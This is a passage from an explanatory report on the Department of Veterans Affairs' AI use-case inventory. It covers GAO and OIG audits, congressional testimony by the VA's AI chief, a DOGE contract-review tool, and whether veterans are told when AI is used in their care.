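- Define which clinical uses of the chatbots are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks. Bartrum agreed in principle and promised guidance that would include penalties for inappropriate use.
- Evaluate whether the chatbots need the safeguards that the VA applies to high-impact tools such as the scribe. Bartrum agreed and promised testing, impact assessments and monitoring for clinical use, but did not commit to changing the label.
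- Add AI to the existing patient safety programs and train staff to report problems. Bartrum agreed, and VHA's patient safety center is working to add AI to the reporting system.

The target date for all three recommendations is April 2027, a year after the deadline for safeguards on high-impact AI. VA OIG lists them all as open.

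## Whether the list is complete: Worthington's account and the outside checks

Worthington wrote in his statement for the September 2025 House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing that the inventory placed the VA "among the most transparent health care systems in the country regarding AI". The VA could fill in every field on OMB's form and still miss some of its AI. Even if it listed every use, veterans might not learn about the ones that affect them. GAO has checked the fields repeatedly, but no outside body is known to have searched the department for unlisted tools.

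Worthington also wrote that the VA "first released" its inventory in December 2024. The VA had published earlier lists, including the one he cited to Congress in February 2024, so he presumably meant the first edition under Young's rules.

### Missing and incorrect fields

GAO's audit began before Worthington took the AI post. For its December 2023 report, GAO examined the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 23 civilian agencies, 20 of which had AI uses to report. The CIO Council had instructed agencies to provide at least a name, a contact, a summary, a life cycle stage and a statement of whether the agency could release the entry publicly. Five agencies supplied all of this information, while the inventories of the other 15, including the VA, had gaps or errors.

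The VA had submitted 40 entries. GAO found that it had left out some required information, but did not list the missing fields. The one error GAO described was in the life cycle stage. The form offered four choices: planned, or in production for less than six months, less than a year, or more than a year. The VA had entered "FDA approved", which means that a company may sell a device but does not show whether any VA hospital uses it.

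The VA agreed to GAO's recommendation that it complete and correct the list, but in a letter of November 9, 2023, it wrote that its data had no gaps or inaccuracies, that none of the standard choices was accurate for the entry, and that OMB had accepted the submission. GAO answered that the instructions told agencies to pick from the list and gave them a separate column for comments. GAO's argument was stronger, because the VA could have chosen a stage and explained the difficulty in the comments column. GAO did withdraw another finding, that the VA had wrongly included research projects, because the instructions allowed some of them.

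The letter also bears on the VA's disputed total for 2023. The department told GAO that it had identified "significantly more use cases" that year than in 2022, when it had 40. GAO still gave 40 as the 2023 total in its later review. It may have counted the 2022 list again. That is at least as likely as the explanation that OMB's 2023 file held only operational projects.

Worthington inherited GAO's recommendation but was not responsible for the list that GAO audited. GAO recorded the VA's responsible AI official in September 2023 as a "Director", which fits Alterovitz, the director of the National Artificial Intelligence Institute. The VA had asked GAO to close the recommendation immediately, citing a new working group and a quality check by a compliance office, but had sent no evidence of either. In June 2024 the department gave GAO its 2023 inventory, and GAO found that the inventory still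 lacked required information.

The recommendation was still open in September 2025, nine months after the VA published Worthington's first edition. Harris warned in her written statement for the hearing that without an accurate inventory, the VA's management of AI "could be based on faulty data". She did not report a finding on the 2024 list, so the open recommendation does not prove that the list had gaps.

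In *VA Disability Benefits*, GAO's chief scientist, Thomas (2026), told the same subcommittee on July 13, 2026 that the VA had implemented the recommendation by including all the required information in its 2025 inventory. That inventory was Worthington's second, and he deserves some credit for resolving a problem that had been open for two and a half years.

The VA may still have left out some uses. In its 2023 audit, GAO compared the entries with the instructions and looked for duplicates and for projects that did not belong. Auditors can find an entry with no contact this way, but not a scanner whose owner never answered the VA's request, because the inventory has no row for it. A completed field can also be wrong. GAO had asked the VA to supply the missing information and to take steps to make its data match the instructions, but Thomas's explanation covers only the first request.

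### Uses that may be missing

At the September 2025 hearing, Representative Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, described the VA's 172 facilities as "172 different silos" and told Worthington that the 2024 entries seemed to come from only a few of them. Worthington replied that the VA "did attempt to have a pretty comprehensive review process" to gather uses from across the country. Luttrell said he "did not get anything out of that". Worthington then said more firmly that AI was in use at facilities across the country and that "this inventory covers those uses".

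Worthington gave no figure for how many facilities had responded. When Luttrell said that several sites had told him they lacked the infrastructure for AI, Worthington answered with a weaker claim than the one he had just made, saying that many sites were starting to use AI-assisted medical devices and that "a number of those" were in the inventory.

Luttrell's evidence was also weak. If many sites have no AI, a list drawn from a minority of sites could still be complete. The number of entries can't show whether the list is complete either, because one entry can cover a product used at many hospitals, as GI Genius was. A better test would start from records that the VA keeps for other reasons. For example, Worthington said in his written statement that VHA had deployed 84 authorized AI-assisted devices. An auditor could look for each one in the inventory, then visit a sample of hospitals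 and check what else they were using.

Such a check would probably be hardest for AI built into other products. Worthington told Luttrell that "increasingly, every solution we buy" from private companies would have AI embedded in it. An office may buy scheduling or records software without thinking of it as an AI project, or a supplier may add an AI feature to a product the office already owns. The office then has to notice the change before it can report it.

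VA OIG identified another way projects can be left off the list. In a June 2026 review, it found that VHA program offices and field staff develop and buy their own AI, sometimes consulting the National Artificial Intelligence Institute or the chief AI officer's team, but that these efforts "do not require formal approval". The institute and the chief AI officer's team had no formal governance relationship in 2025. The inspectors conducted the review between October 2025 and February 2026, while the VA was finishing and publishing its 2025 inventory.

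The inspectors were examining patient safety and did not say that any field project was missing from the inventory. A project that needs no approval as AI may still need an authorization to operate, and Worthington told the subcommittee that AI systems had to obtain one before handling veterans' data. His office had been adding questions about AI to that process. How fully the inventory covers field projects therefore depends on how reliably those questions identify AI and on whether staff report it themselves.

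Some of this looseness was deliberate. In its 2025 AI strategy, the VA described a "dual-track approach" of allowing early experiments and using the lessons to set later standards, because it often did not yet know what to standardize. That is a sensible way to find useful tools, but it means new uses will often begin far from the office that keeps the list.

The inspectors' findings do contradict another of Worthington's assurances. In his written statement, he said that "each use case undergoes an AI Impact Assessment" and called VA GPT a "highly anticipated use case". Yet the inspectors found that the VA had not applied the safeguards for high-impact AI, which include an impact assessment, to VA GPT. Worthington may have meant the shorter screening that every entry receives, but his wording suggested a fuller assessment.

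Clinical note-writing with the VA's chatbots is also the best-documented use that may be missing from the inventory, because the department disclosed Copilot Chat only as a tool for everyday support tasks.

#### The contract-review tool

Another candidate came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. A February 2025 executive order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The investigative news organization ProPublica reported that Sahil Lavingia, a software developer working with DOGE, started at the VA on March 17 and wrote an AI tool for the review the next day. He said the department had 90,000 contracts, too many to review by hand in the time allowed.

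Lavingia told the tool to mark for cancellation, or "munch", anything that was not "directly supporting patient care". ProPublica found that the instructions were unclear and conflicting, and that neither he nor the model had the knowledge to make such judgments. The tool made errors involving internet connectivity, which the VA needs. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes. According to ProPublica, the VA used the tool to identify contracts for possible cancellation, and lawmakers later questioned that use of AI.

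The tool fits OMB's definition of a use case, since someone developed AI and the agency used it in its own work. It is unclear whether the VA included it in the 2025 inventory. A simple first step would be to search the 367 entries for a contract-review tool, but the VA might have described it in unfamiliar terms or withheld the entry from the public version. Leaving it out would not necessarily break the rules, because OMB requires agencies to report a discontinued use as retired if it was on the previous list, and the VA could have started and abandoned this tool between the 2024 and 2025 editions.

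Worthington's testimony does not resolve the question. Representative Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Worthington whether he had worked with six employees she named, including Lavingia. He said he had "come across several of them" and believed they were VA employees, some of whom had at times been introduced as part of DOGE. He said he did not know whether they had accessed patients' records. Budzinski was concerned with data access and did not ask about the contract tool or its place in the inventory.

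#### Automation that the VA does not call AI

A complete AI inventory would still leave out some software that affects veterans. VA Press Secretary Quinn Slaven told a reporter in 2026 that the department's Automated Decision Support system, which helps process claims, should not be confused with AI. Slaven said automation does exactly what its programmers specify, while AI can assess patterns in data. By that reasoning, the VA does not have to list software that applies fixed rules.

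The distinction is reasonable for an AI inventory, but fixed rules can also go wrong. According to Thomas, VA OIG reviewed automated decisions on claims for service-connected deaths and found legal or procedural problems in almost all the decisions and notification letters. A bereaved relative might search a complete AI inventory and still not learn whether a computer had handled a claim.

### What veterans learn from the list

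Tom Barrett, the Michigan Republican who chaired the September 2025 hearing, opened it by saying that veterans "deserve to know when AI is being used in their care". Worthington told Budzinski that the VA relied on its published inventory and strategy to explain uses that veterans never see. She asked whether the department had any way to draw veterans' attention to that information. Worthington said that it listened to their feedback "through a variety of mechanisms" and called their trust critical, but he did not name a way of notifying them.

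Later in the hearing, Worthington gave the inventory a more practical purpose. When Budzinski asked how he would measure the accuracy of AI tools, he said that documenting every use and its owner would let VHA colleagues follow up regularly. A list of owners is useful for that even if no veteran reads it, but informing the public is harder.

Military Times' *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (2026) reported on July 1 that veterans' experiences varied widely. Markus Williams, a Navy veteran, said a nurse asked whether he was comfortable with AI helping take notes during his appointment. He refused, partly because he did not really know how the VA was using it. Tim King, an Army veteran, remembered a "big email" about AI but said nobody had asked for his agreement at an appointment.

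King's experience does not show that the VA broke its own rules. His clinicians may not have been using Ambient AI Scribe. The department was still piloting it, and about 4,000 staff were using it by June 2026, GovCIO Media & Research reported. The interviews show that even direct notice can leave a patient unsure what he is agreeing to, but there are too few of them to show how many veterans are unaware of the VA's AI.

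The form of consent is also unclear. Budzinski had described the scribe pilot in 2025 as opt-in, meaning that a clinician would need the patient's agreement first. Slaven told Military Times that clinicians ask at the start of a visit and explain the tool, but added that they will use it if the veteran "chooses not to opt out". If a patient says nothing, clinicians could use the tool under Slaven's description but not under Budzinski's.

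Jon Retzer, national legislative director of Disabled American Veterans, called the inventory an important step because it brings the VA's uses together in one place. But he told Military Times that it was too general and gave little insight into how the VA monitors tools after deployment, how it evaluates their performance or what happens when something goes wrong. Chris Macinkowicz of the Veterans of Foreign Wars told Military Times that his organization worried less about whether the VA should use AI than about how it managed the systems once they were running.

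Neither man was asking the VA to abandon AI, and some veterans welcome it. Helen Cooper, a Marine Corps veteran and retired VA nurse, told Military Times that she would prefer AI-assisted notes to the incomplete or inaccurate records she said overworked staff produce. In The War Horse, a Marine Corps veteran known as Chip described using a chatbot to write the narrative for a disability claim, after which the VA raised his rating to 100 percent. He was still uneasy to learn that the department was developing AI to help staff sift through claims evidence.

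Retzer's criticism is stronger than the complaint that few people read the inventory. Better publicity would help veterans find it, but each entry describes only a tool's general purpose, so veterans cannot learn from it whether the tool influenced a decision or medical note in their own case. Even specialist reporters have misread the list, treating planned and retired projects as active.

Mohammad Ghassemi, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, suggested something closer to what Retzer wants. He told the September 2025 hearing that patients should be able to see which parts of their care came from an AI model, an academic paper or a clinician's judgment, as shoppers can read the ingredients on a food label. VA OIG found that the VA had no means of identifying records created with AI, so it could not do this for notes that clinicians draft with its chatbots. In its plan for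 clinical use of the chatbots, VHA promises "transparency mechanisms" but does not say whether they will include telling the patient.
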